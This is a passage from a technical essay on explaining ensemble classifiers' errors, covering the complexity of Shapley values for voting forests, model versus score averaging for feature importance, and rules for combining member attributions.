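Explaining the label chosen by a vote can also take far more computation than explaining an averaged output. Because Shapley values are linear, those of an averaged output can be computed one member at a time, so the total time is only the sum of the members' times. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that, for trees that output numbers, this takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They also prove that computing Shapley values for a label decided by majority vote is NP-hard, even with a fixed baseline. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

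Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a forest. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies all of $m$ clauses, such as "$x_1$ or $x_3$ or not $x_4$". For each clause, the forest has a tree that votes 1 only if the clause is satisfied and an extra feature $e$ equals 1. It also has $m-1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority needs $m$ votes, so the forest outputs 1 only if every clause is satisfied and $e = 1$. With an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, the Shapley formula covers every setting of the variables. The Shapley value of $e$ is then positive exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to compute it would also be a fast way to solve every such puzzle. The individual trees' Shapley values are easy to compute because each tree deals with only one clause.

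Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare voting ensembles with their single members on five questions about a prediction. For decision trees the results are:

| Question | One tree | Voting ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Do these features alone guarantee the prediction? | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
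| What is the smallest set of features whose change could alter it? | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| With these features fixed, how often does it hold? | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| What are the Shapley values of the label? | Polynomial | #P-hard |

In every row, the ensemble's problem belongs to a complexity class widely believed to be harder than the single tree's. The third question is especially relevant to errors, because in a two-class problem the answer is the smallest change that would correct the prediction. For a single tree, one can go through the leaves that predict the other class and count how many of the input's features conflict with the path to each. For $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each, one may have to check combinations of leaves, and there are $m^k$ of them. With ten leaves per tree, three trees have 1,000 combinations and a hundred trees have $10^{100}$.

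Using fewer trees therefore makes an ensemble easier to explain, but making the trees smaller doesn't help much if there are many of them. Even two linear models are enough to make the third question NP-complete. Neural networks show no such gap between a single model and an ensemble, because one can rewrite an ensemble of networks as a single larger network in polynomial time, and explaining one network is already hard.

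These are worst-case results about exact answers, so they don't rule out good approximations. Answering the question separately for each member doesn't always avoid the problem. In the three-member vote above, changing $x_2$ corrects the third member but leaves the ensemble's answer wrong.

### Loss-based importance depends on the order

Loss-based importance isn't linear in the model because the loss is a curved function of the prediction. Take one example whose true value is 1. Two members predict 1.4 and 0.6, and both predict 0.5 without the feature. With squared loss:

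| Predictor | Loss without the feature | Loss with the feature | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member predicting 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Member predicting 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Averaged model, predicting 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Score averaging gives 0.09 and model averaging gives 0.25. The members' errors are in opposite directions, so averaging the outputs cancels them, but averaging the losses does not.

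An identity that *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) traces to a 1995 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby accounts for the gap of 0.16:

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - \bar f)^2 .$$

The last term, the ambiguity, measures how far the members' predictions are from their mean. To prove the identity, as *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) does for weighted members, one writes each member's error as the ensemble's error plus a deviation and expands the square. The cross term vanishes because the deviations sum to zero. Using the identity once with the feature and once without it gives

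$$I(\bar f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m I(f_m) + \text{ambiguity with the feature} - \text{ambiguity without it}.$$

In the example, the ambiguity is 0.16 with the feature and 0 without it. Score averaging can also give the higher importance. If both members predict 0.8 with the feature, but 0.9 and 0.1 without it, score averaging gives 0.37 and model averaging gives 0.21. Model averaging therefore assigns more importance than score averaging does to features that make the members disagree, and less to features that make them agree.

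*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the identity to other losses, including some for classification, each with its own diversity term. So the order of averaging also matters for classifiers, although how much it matters depends on the loss.

### Which order estimates importance better

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend model averaging for loss-based importance. They want to estimate a property of the data. Let $f_\star$ be the predictor with the lowest possible expected loss, and $f_\star^{-j}$ the best predictor that doesn't use feature $j$. The true importance of $j$ is the difference between their expected losses. LOCO (leave one covariate out) estimates it by training one model with the feature and another without it, then comparing their losses on test data.

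A trained model's excess risk $\mathcal{E}$ is its expected loss minus that of the best predictor. The main theorem says that, for $n$ examples,

$$\text{estimated importance} - \text{true importance} = \mathcal{E}^{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}^{-j}$ is the excess risk of the model trained without the feature, and the last term is sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Neural networks and random forests often approach the best predictor more slowly than that, so the excess risks dominate. Score averaging leaves them at the members' average level. Model averaging reduces both for any convex loss, such as squared loss, or at least doesn't increase them.

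How far they fall depends on how similar the members are. If $B$ members' predictions each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{1}{B^2}\Big(B\sigma^2 + B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big).$$

The average of ten members with a correlation of 0.5 has 55% of a single member's variance. Adding more members can't lower this below 50%, so reducing their correlation eventually helps more.

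Proposition 4.7 of the paper makes the stronger claim that, for LOCO with squared loss, the error of model averaging equals the error of score averaging times $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$, apart from sampling error. The proof splits each excess risk into squared bias and variance, and uses the fact that averaging doesn't change a model's bias. But the estimation error is a difference between two models, one with the feature and one without, so bias drops out of the result only if their squared biases are equal. The two models' members must also have the same correlation. Neither condition is in the proposition. The last lines of the proof also contain a misprinted sign and give the factor as $1 + (1-\rho)/B$, which would mean averaging increases the error.

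An invented case with ten members and a correlation of 0.5 shows why the biases matter:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance of one member | Excess risk of one member | Excess risk of the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| With the feature | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.185 |
| Error in the importance | | | −0.020 | +0.025 |

Both excess risks fall considerably, but the error in the importance changes sign and becomes slightly larger. The members' two excess risks had almost cancelled, and averaging reduced them by different amounts. The error predicted from the proposition would have been −0.011. So the theory gives good reason to expect model averaging to help, but does not guarantee it.

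The simulations suggest that such cases are not typical. Paillard and colleagues used three artificial datasets with 20 features and as much noise as signal, and repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. They treated the importance estimated from 100,000 examples as the truth. For both LOCO and SAGE, model averaging gave scores closer to the truth and was generally better at separating relevant features from irrelevant ones. Score averaging sometimes had lower variance, but its bias made its total error higher. The advantage of model averaging was larger when the members had trained on different resamples than when they differed only in the randomness of training. It persisted in a simulation with 100 features.

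Averaging the members' permutation importance scores gave almost the same result as computing permutation importance for the averaged model, even though the averaged models predicted much better than their members. Paillard and colleagues explain that permutation importance tests the same model on the original and the shuffled data, so most of the excess risk cancels. The ambiguity identity also suggests this, since the two approaches agree whenever the members disagree about equally on both versions of the data.

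In one of their experiments, classifiers sorted 572 breast cancer patients into four subtypes from the measured activity of 50 genes. Ten of the genes were known drivers of the subtypes, and the researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 among the patients so that those genes carried no information. Model averaging found the drivers with fewer false candidates, for both neural networks and logistic regression. The scores were averaged over all patients, not only the misclassified ones.

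The largest study used blood proteins to predict body mass index for 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a British health database. The researchers kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins most strongly associated with body mass index, and trained ten gradient-boosting models on different resamples. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average member. Both ways of averaging identified leptin and other well-known markers of obesity. Model averaging also gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, but the error bars on their score-averaged importances largely overlapped zero.

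Both proteins have known links to insulin and body fat, so the result is plausible, but nobody knows the true importances in this dataset. The ten models also had very different settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and tree depths from 5 to 30. Some were probably much worse than others, which would favour model averaging more than if the models had been similar.

An appendix to the paper shows, as derived above, that averaging the members' Integrated Gradients gives exactly the same attribution as applying Integrated Gradients to the averaged model. The title's advice therefore doesn't apply to the usual way of explaining a single error. An analyst who averages the Integrated Gradients of the members that repeat the error has already explained the average of those members.

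### A better model may not make the mistake

Even where the order of averaging and explaining matters, Paillard and colleagues' recommendation is meant for estimating feature importance for the best possible predictor, not for explaining why a particular model erred. They treat a model's departures from that predictor as estimation error, but those departures may fully explain the model's mistake.

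Here is an invented two-class example, with the squared loss of the probability that each model gives to the true class:

| Model | Probability with the feature | Probability without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.55 |
| Second member | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.24 |
| Third member | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.24 |
| Averaged model | 0.67 | 0.57 | +0.08 |

The original model would have classified the input correctly without the feature. But the feature helped the other two models, and the averaged model classifies the input correctly, so explaining the averaged model makes the feature look useful. Averaging the scores of all three models gives −0.02, which is hardly more informative. Only the original model's own score shows that the feature caused its error.

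The conference's lay summary of *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* compares score averaging to several juries that each hear one witness and then pool their verdicts, and model averaging to one jury that hears every witness. The single jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. But if one model in the ensemble misclassifies a case that the averaged model gets right, explaining the averaged model won't show why that model made the error.

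Averaging doesn't remove every error, however. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) trained a network to tell melanomas from benign skin growths and averaged its predictions over more and more dropout passes. Accuracy over the whole test set showed no clear trend. But it rose with the number of passes on images that the average of unlimited passes would classify correctly, and fell on the others. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, this pattern holds once the ensemble is large enough.

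The log loss fell for both groups of images. On the second group, the ensemble improved by this measure, which loss-based importance uses, even as it misclassified the images more often. A lower excess risk therefore doesn't mean a particular error has gone away.

So it is worth checking whether the averaged model also misclassifies the input before explaining it. If it does, explaining it is a reasonable way to study what misleads models of this kind. If it predicts the true class, the explanation is about a correct answer, and the analyst has to go back to the original model or average only the members that repeat the error. When the ensemble itself is the classifier in use, the output to explain is its combined prediction, since that is where the error occurred.

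## What a mean hides and other ways to combine scores

The mean attribution of the error-repeating members exactly explains the average of those models, but it may not describe any single one of them. Take the six credit models that wrongly predicted default for a borrower who repaid. Suppose this time that three of them, the address members, relied on the change of address, and the other three, the income members, relied on income:

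| Feature | Address members | Income members | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | +2.4 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Income | −0.9 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Arrears | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Log-odds, with base value −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Income caused the income members' error. Without its +0.5, their log-odds would be −0.2 and they would have predicted repayment. But the mean gives income a negative score, as if it had counted against the wrong prediction, so a developer who saw only the mean would have no reason to examine income. The median has the same problem here because, with three members on each side, it falls halfway between them and equals the mean.

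*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case of this cancellation, in which scores of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$ average to zero although each is at least $v$ in size. The three scores come from three explanation methods applied to one network, and several of the combination rules below were designed for that situation. One network has only one way of computing its answer, so it can make sense to look for a compromise between conflicting explanations of it. When one method explains several networks, each set of scores may be right about its own network. If so, the disagreement shows how the networks differ, and a rule that removes it loses that information.

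### Reporting the spread

The simplest addition to the mean is the standard deviation of each feature's score across members. In the example, it is 1.2 for the change of address, 0.7 for income and 0 for arrears. A mean score of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.7 suggests that income may have no consistent sign. The standard error of the mean would not show this. With 600 members split the same way, it would be about 0.03 for income, and the mean would look like precise evidence that income opposed the error.

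Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, show that the spread of the scores also explains something else: why the members' outputs differ. They start from the variance of the outputs, a common measure of an ensemble's uncertainty. This variance is a weighted sum of products of two members' outputs. If each output is the sum of its attributions, apart from a constant, each product splits into terms for pairs of features. Collecting the terms gives

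$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)^2 = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Cov}_m(a_i, a_j).$$

For the six credit models, arrears contributes nothing and the rest of the matrix is:

| | Change of address | Income | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | 1.44 | −0.84 | 0.60 |
| Income | −0.84 | 0.49 | −0.35 |

The four entries add up to 0.25, the variance of the six log-odds. Bley and colleagues suggest reducing the matrix to one number per feature by taking either the diagonal entries or the row sums. The diagonal entries are ordinary variances and are never negative. The row sums also include the interactions, and each equals the covariance between a feature's score and the output. Income's row sum is negative because income counted against default in the members where the address counted most towards default, which brought the outputs closer together. The entry of −0.84 is the best clue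 to the mixed reasons because it shows that the two features offset each other from member to member, which separate standard deviations can't show.

However, variance across members does not measure a feature's importance, because it is zero for a feature that contributes equally in all of them. The contrast between members that were wrong and members that were right also gives such a feature zero.

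Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested the diagonal scores with eight metrics in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, using a wine-quality dataset with 11 features and a dataset of handwritten digits. They created the ensemble members by randomly switching off either units or connections in a single network. When they repeated the calculation on the wine data with new random seeds, Integrated Gradients and two other deterministic methods ranked the features almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The correlations for sampled Shapley values and LIME were only 0.01 to 0.13, which suggests that much of the variance came from the explainer's own sampling.

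Cosine similarity would have hidden this failure, because it was about 0.95 for those two methods as well. Their variances were spread almost evenly over the 11 features, and any two nearly even sets of positive numbers have a cosine close to 1.

Other metrics conflicted more clearly. Sampled Shapley values did best on a metric that measures how much the scores change after a small change to the input. In another test, the researchers set one wine feature to an extreme value and checked whether it rose in the variance ranking, which it did with the deterministic methods. But when they inverted patches of the digit images, the altered patches fell in the ranking with every method. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, and they present their experiments as illustrations, not general findings. None of the experiments examined classifier errors separately. The safest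 lesson for error analysis is to use a deterministic attribution method when measuring spread.

### Keeping what most members agree on

Even when importance scores vary widely between ensemble members, some conclusions can hold for all of them. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained five small networks on artificial data in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, played identical roles. At the input they examined, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ varied more between networks than those of the other two features, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ were the two most important features in all five networks.

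The mean had the opposite fault of implying too much certainty. It put $x_2$ ahead of $x_1$, by 4.65 to 3.90, although the data gave no reason to prefer either. Averaging the features' ranks also put $x_2$ first. Four of the five networks ranked $x_2$ higher, but the one that ranked $x_1$ higher had the second-lowest test error.

Their remedy is to keep only the statements that hold in every model that performs well. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of features are unranked. Applied to the sizes of the scores in the six credit models, it would place income above arrears and leave the change of address unranked against both. All six models also agree that arrears counted slightly towards default, but they disagree on the sign of income's score. This summary is accurate, but it doesn't show that there were two routes to the error. A single unusual member can also remove any statement,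 so adding members can shorten the list but never lengthen it.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, allow a few members to dissent. For each feature they take a percentile of its scores across members:

- The intersection map uses the 5th percentile. A feature is positive there only if about 95% of members gave it a positive score.
- The union map uses the 95th percentile. A feature scores highly there if even one member in twenty scored it highly.
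- A third map is based on how often a feature's score clears a small threshold, which they set at 5% of the largest score in any member.

For the credit models, the threshold is 0.12:

| Feature | Intersection | Mean | Union | Members above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | 0 | +1.2 | +2.4 | 50% |
| Income | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 50% |
| Arrears | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0% |

The union shows that income supported the error in some members, and the last column gives the proportion. But these maps don't explain any model either, because each percentile comes from a different mix of members. With the base value, the union scores add up to a log-odds of 2.7, more than double that of any member. The intersection scores add up to −1.1, which would predict repayment. The union also can't show that the address and income supported the error in *different* members.

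Bykov and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 images of digits pasted onto random photographs, using 100 separately trained networks. They measured how much of the positive score lay on the digit, and how well the scores ranked digit pixels above background pixels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Map | Positive score on the digit | Ranking of digit pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25% | 0.50 |
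| Mean | 94% | 0.50 |
| Intersection | 99.99% | 0.16 |
| Union | 77% | 0.88 |
| Threshold map | 90% | 0.79 |

They take this to mean that the intersection is reliable but incomplete, while the union covers more of the digit and also some background. However, a ranking score of 0.16 is much worse than chance, so the intersection must have ranked most digit pixels below the background. Perhaps the members' scores vary most on the digit, which would make low percentiles strongly negative there and high percentiles strongly positive. The union's good result would then partly reflect variation between members rather than importance.

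On images of lung tissue, with random variants of a single network, the score for ranking cancerous areas rose steadily from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th, compared with 0.66 for the mean. An earlier paper by the same group, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020), instead supports using a low percentile. When the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels in digits and photographs with random values, the output for the true class fell faster if they chose the pixels by the 5th percentile than by an ordinary single-network map. Low percentiles may therefore be better for finding a few decisive pixels, and high ones for outlining a whole object.

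Outlining the object is a poor goal when explaining errors. If a network mistakes a sledge for a shovel because of the snow, an accurate map should highlight the snow, and so would score badly on a test of how well it outlines the sledge. A more relevant result from the 2021 paper involves photographs of horses, some with a watermark in one corner. The watermark stayed prominent in the intersection map, so nearly all the sampled versions of the network relied on it. Although these predictions were correct, one would hope to find a shared cue like this when explaining a repeated error.

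### Ranks and votes

Another approach replaces each member's scores with ranks, which removes differences in scale. Vascotto and colleagues rank features by the absolute size of their scores and combine $L$ rankings as

$$\bar r_j = \frac{\sum_l w_{lj}\, r_{lj}}{\sum_l w_{lj}}\,(1 + 0.15\, n_j),$$

where $r_{lj}$ is the rank of feature $j$ in explanation $l$, and $n_j$ is the number of explanations that disagree about its sign. A lower result means a more important feature. The weights $w_{lj}$ are larger for small scores, which pushes down features that some explanations consider unimportant. They also involve dividing by the score's size, so they are undefined when a score is zero, as it is for the change of address in the income members.

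With equal weights, the average ranks are 1.5 for income, 2.0 for the change of address and 2.5 for arrears. Income comes first, which corrects the impression that the mean gives. But three members disagree with the other three about the sign of income, so the penalty raises its result to 2.2 and puts the change of address first, provided a zero score doesn't count as a disagreement. The penalty was designed for three explanations, where at most one can be in the minority. In an evenly split ensemble of 100 it would multiply a rank by 8.5, so the share of dissenting members would be a more sensible basis than their number. A penalty based on the share would still move the feature whose conflicting role most needs attention down the ranking.

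The published test of this rule combined three explanation methods for one network and measured how stable the combined ranking was under small changes to the input. On the Adult income data, the combined ranking was about as stable as the three methods were on average, so it was no more stable than the best of them.

Voting rules treat each ranking as a ballot:

- Borda count gives a feature one point for every feature ranked below it and adds up the points.
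- Reciprocal rank fusion adds up $1/(k+\text{rank})$, where $k$ is a constant, so high places count for more.
- Kemeny–Young chooses the order that contradicts the ballots on the fewest pairs of features.
- The Schulze method counts how many ballots prefer each feature in every pair, and uses chains of majority wins to settle cycles.

The outcome for the credit models depends on whether each member ranks features by the size of their scores or by how strongly they supported the error:

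| Rule | Ranked by size | Ranked by support for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Income, address, arrears | Three-way tie |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | Income, address, arrears | Address and income tie, then arrears |
| Kemeny–Young | Three orders tie, all with income above arrears | All six orders tie |
| Schulze | Income above arrears, address tied with both | Three-way tie |

Ranking the features by support gives the income members the exact reverse of the address members' order, so most of the rules tie the features. Reciprocal rank fusion can separate them because it scores a first and a third place higher than two second places. It comes closest to revealing the two reasons, but it can't show which reason applied to which members.

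Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, compared these rules with the mean at a conference in April 2026. The theory behind the rules assumes that there is one true ranking $\pi^*$, and that the probability of observing a ranking $\pi$ falls exponentially with its distance from the true one, $P(\pi) \propto e^{-\gamma d(\pi,\pi^*)}$. Their main experiment combined ten explanation methods for one network. They tried all ten, and then only the best few, choosing the smallest number whose distances from the combined ranking fitted this pattern. To test a ranking, they masked the 20 highest-ranked patches of each image and measured the network's performance, where lower is better. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs, the best single explanation method scored 0.34:

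| Rule | All ten explanations | Selected explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.37 | Not reported |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Voting beat the best single explanation only after selection. Without a result for the mean of the selected explanations, we can't tell how much of the gain came from voting and how much from dropping poor explanations. On a second measure, based on whether masking changed the predicted class, the best single explanation still did better on these photographs, scoring 0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43 (lower is better). On a set of skin images, the selected versions did better on both measures.

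Xu and colleagues also combined explanations from models trained on disjoint parts of the data. They found no meaningful difference from training all the models on the same data, but give no figures. This finding supports relaxing the assumption that the rankings are independent. It doesn't support the assumption that there is one true ranking, which fails when members make the same error for different reasons. Selecting members to fit that assumption could make the problem worse, because the easiest way to make the six credit models fit is to drop one of the two types.

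### Clustering members before averaging

Clustering avoids the cancellation by averaging only members with similar attributions. In their 2021 paper, Bykov and colleagues adapt a method called SpRAy, which researchers originally used to compare explanations of many different inputs. For one input explained by many members, the steps are:

1. Scale each member's map and, for images, reduce its resolution.
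2. Link each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Let $M$ be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and $D$ the diagonal matrix with each map's number of links.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - M$. The number of zeros is the number of completely separate groups, and values close to zero suggest groups with few links between them.
4. Assign the maps to that number of clusters, using the eigenvectors.
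5. Average the maps within each cluster, and report the share of members it contains.

For the six credit models with $k=2$, each member links to the two others of its type. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two clusters. Each contains half the members, and their means are the two columns of scores at the start. Unlike a percentile map, each mean explains the average of the models in its cluster, and its scores still add up to a prediction of default. With $k=3$, each member would also have to link to one of the other type, so the two groups would no longer be separate.

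Clustering seems the best of these rules for repeated errors, since it is the only one that recovers both reasons and shows which members had each. The evidence is thin, though. In the published demonstration, random variants of one small network produced seven clusters of maps for one picture of trousers. Bykov and colleagues interpret the clusters as different prediction strategies, but they report no test in which the true strategies were known. The method can also divide a smooth range of scores into groups that mean little. A simple check is to repeat the clustering with other values of $k$ and with a second batch of members. It would also help to test whether removing a cluster's main feature changes the predictions of its own members more than those of the others.

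### Scaling, and how many members to train

Scaling can change the result of any rule that uses the size of the scores. For the credit models it even changes the sign of income in the mean:

| Scaling before averaging | Change of address | Income | Arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.20 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Divide all members by the largest score, 2.4 | +0.50 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Scale each member's positive and negative scores separately to a maximum of 1 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.12 |
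| Scale each member's scores to a vector of length 1 | +0.47 | +0.31 | +0.12 |

Vascotto and colleagues use vectors of length 1 when they average different explanation methods, which makes sense because the methods have no common scale. Scores from members explained with the same method, baseline and target are usually comparable already. Dividing them all by one number, as Bykov and colleagues do before applying their threshold, keeps their relative sizes. Scaling each member's scores separately makes more sense when clustering members by the pattern of their scores rather than their strength.

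The rules also need different numbers of members. A standard deviation from six members is very rough. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, compared with about 0.8 to 1.3 times for 30 members. With fewer than 20 members, the 5th percentile is little more than the lowest score. It takes 59 members, all giving a feature a positive score, to be 95% confident that at least 95% of all such models would do the same. Bykov and colleagues found 100 samples enough for a coarse but stable picture. For clustering, 29 members give a 95% chance of including at least one that uses a route found in a tenth of models, but a recognisable cluster would take several times more. Rank and voting rules work with only a few ballots, but a few can't show how common each ranking is.

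These numbers refer to members that repeat the error. If half of all retrained models repeat it, collecting 100 such members requires training about 200 models. Running one network repeatedly with dropout would avoid this retraining, but that network may have learned only one of the routes.

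## Measured effects of averaging on explanations

Researchers who average explanations over ensemble members have judged the results in three ways. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone retrains the models. Agreement with people is how well the highlighted features match those a person would pick. Faithfulness is how accurately the scores describe what influenced the model's output. Most published results measure stability, and they cover predictions in general, not errors.

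### More agreement after averaging

Black and colleagues, whose selective ensembles abstain when the vote is too close, trained 500 neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets, changing only the random seed. In a second batch, the networks differed only in which single training example was left out. They used plain gradients to explain predictions on test inputs and counted how many of the five most important features two networks shared. As a baseline, they compared one network's explanations of different inputs.

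| Dataset | Same network, different inputs | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| Adult income | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| Seizure | 14% | 12% | 25% |
| Warfarin dose | 37% | 67% | 92% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 55% | 76% | 91% |

On the Seizure data, which are recordings of brain activity, two networks' explanations of the same recording were no more alike than one network's explanations of different recordings. On a measure of visual similarity, two networks' maps of the same Fashion-MNIST garment scored 0.25, while one network's maps of different garments scored 0.50. For images of bowel tissue, two networks' maps of the same image scored 0.82, while one network's maps of different images scored 0.18. The tissue networks all started from pre-trained weights, which probably accounts for much of their agreement.

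The researchers then formed ensembles of 5 to 20 networks and averaged the gradients of all members, including those that disagreed with the majority. Averaging roughly doubled agreement on the main measures, and agreement was higher for larger ensembles. Abstaining raised agreement further on German Credit, where many votes were close.

Part of that last gain may arise because abstaining removes most of the inputs on which two ensembles predict different classes. In a two-class network, the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites. If each ensemble's attributions are computed for the class it predicts, the attributions on those inputs will point in opposite directions even if the ensembles use the features identically. Fixing the target class, as one does when explaining a particular error, avoids this problem without discarding any inputs.

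Abstaining excludes some inputs but keeps every ensemble member, and it leaves most errors in place, based on calculations from the published accuracy and abstention rates. Ensembles of 20 that always answered misclassified 25% of German Credit cases. Those that could abstain still got 17% wrong, so about two-thirds of the errors remained. On the other six datasets, between 76% and 96% remained. In a two-class task, an ensemble of 20 answers only if at least 15 members agree, so at least three-quarters of the members make each remaining error. The average attribution over all members should then be fairly close to the average over the members that make the error. Black and colleagues didn't report attributions for these errors separately.

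Ley and colleagues wanted the same stability from fewer trained networks. Besides adding noise to a network's weights, which they call local exploration, they searched globally, along curves between networks. For two networks with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the curve is

$$w(t) = t^2\,w_B + 2t(1-t)\,c + (1-t)^2\,w_A, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

Training adjusts the control point $c$ until the loss is low all along the curve. Every value of $t$ then gives the weights of another usable network, so one curve can supply many ensemble members. In practice, the researchers trained the two end points along with the curve. A third method combined the first two by sampling networks along each curve and adding noise to them.

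The researchers trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets and compared 50 non-overlapping ensembles of each kind. Each ensemble used four trained networks, and the explanations came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The table shows how often two ensembles had the same five most important features with the same signs.

| Dataset | Single networks | Ordinary ensembles | Curves and noise combined |
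|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German Credit | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Adult income | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Default Credit | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 57% | 75% | 83% |

This is a strict test, especially on German Credit and Default Credit, which have 70 and 90 features. Requiring only partial overlap gives much higher figures, such as 69% for ordinary ensembles on German Credit. The combined method saves training time but not prediction time, since it runs 50 noisy variants of each of ten trained networks, or 500 networks in total.

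Ley and colleagues dropped networks whose accuracy was more than one percentage point below the mean, but they didn't select networks by what each predicted for the input being explained. They always explained the favourable class, such as low credit risk. The networks misclassified between 17% and 27% of test cases, so a sizeable minority of the explanations behind these averages were for misclassified inputs. They could have reported results separately for correct and incorrect predictions without any further training.

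### Why two averages resemble each other

Averages become more alike for a statistical reason that has nothing to do with whether they are good explanations. Suppose each member's attribution is a common pattern plus an independent deviation, and that the attributions of any two members have correlation $r$. The correlation between the averages of two separate groups of $n$ members is then

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r},$$

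while the correlation between one of those averages and a single model outside the group is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r+(1-r)/n}} .$$

For networks with different seeds on German Credit, Black and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.28. The formulas give the following values:

| Members averaged | Two ensembles | An ensemble and an outside model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
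| 20 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

As the ensemble grows, the first correlation approaches 1, but the second approaches only $\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.53 here. Real attributions won't fit these assumptions exactly, but an averaged explanation can become almost perfectly repeatable and still be a mediocre description of the model that made the error.

Work from 2026 puts similar arithmetic to use. DASH, the method that Caraker and colleagues recommend for correlated features, computes each feature's mean absolute Shapley value in every retrained model and averages these over the models. It reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small compared with its variation. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap in importance between two features and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gap across models. If the average of $M$ models is roughly normal, it ranks the pair the wrong way round with probability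 $\Phi(-\sqrt{M}\,\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their formula for the number of models needed is

$$M_{\min} = \lceil 2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2 \rceil .$$

The constant is the square of 1.645, which corresponds to a 5% chance of a reversed ranking.

Caraker and colleagues also state that 25 models reduce reversals to below 1%. By the same calculation, this holds only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations. If the gap is only 0.2 standard deviations, the probability of a reversal is 16%, and if the features are truly equal, it is 50% regardless of the number of models. Reporting ties is therefore essential to the method.

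DASH measures importance over a dataset, so it doesn't directly address single errors, but the formula can be applied to them. In the example of the six credit models, half made the error because of the change of address and half because of income. The gap between the two features' mean scores is 1.4, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the formula gives five as the number of models to average. If each model is equally likely to be of either type, an average of five ranks the change of address first 97% of the time. The ranking is stable even though half the models made the error because of income.

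DASH, the procedure described in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), keeps models with good validation scores and then picks a varied subset. It doesn't consider what they predict for the input being explained. One experiment replaced Shapley values with LIME on breast cancer data. The procedure was set to select ten models from 30 but ended up with an effective three, and the top features came from the same clinical families as before. This shows that the procedure works with another explainer, but not whether its explanations are right or how well it explains misclassified tumours.

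### Stability gained by changing the models

Explanations can also become more stable as the models get worse. When Ley and colleagues increased the noise in the weights, agreement between explanations could keep rising even as accuracy fell, so they capped the noise.

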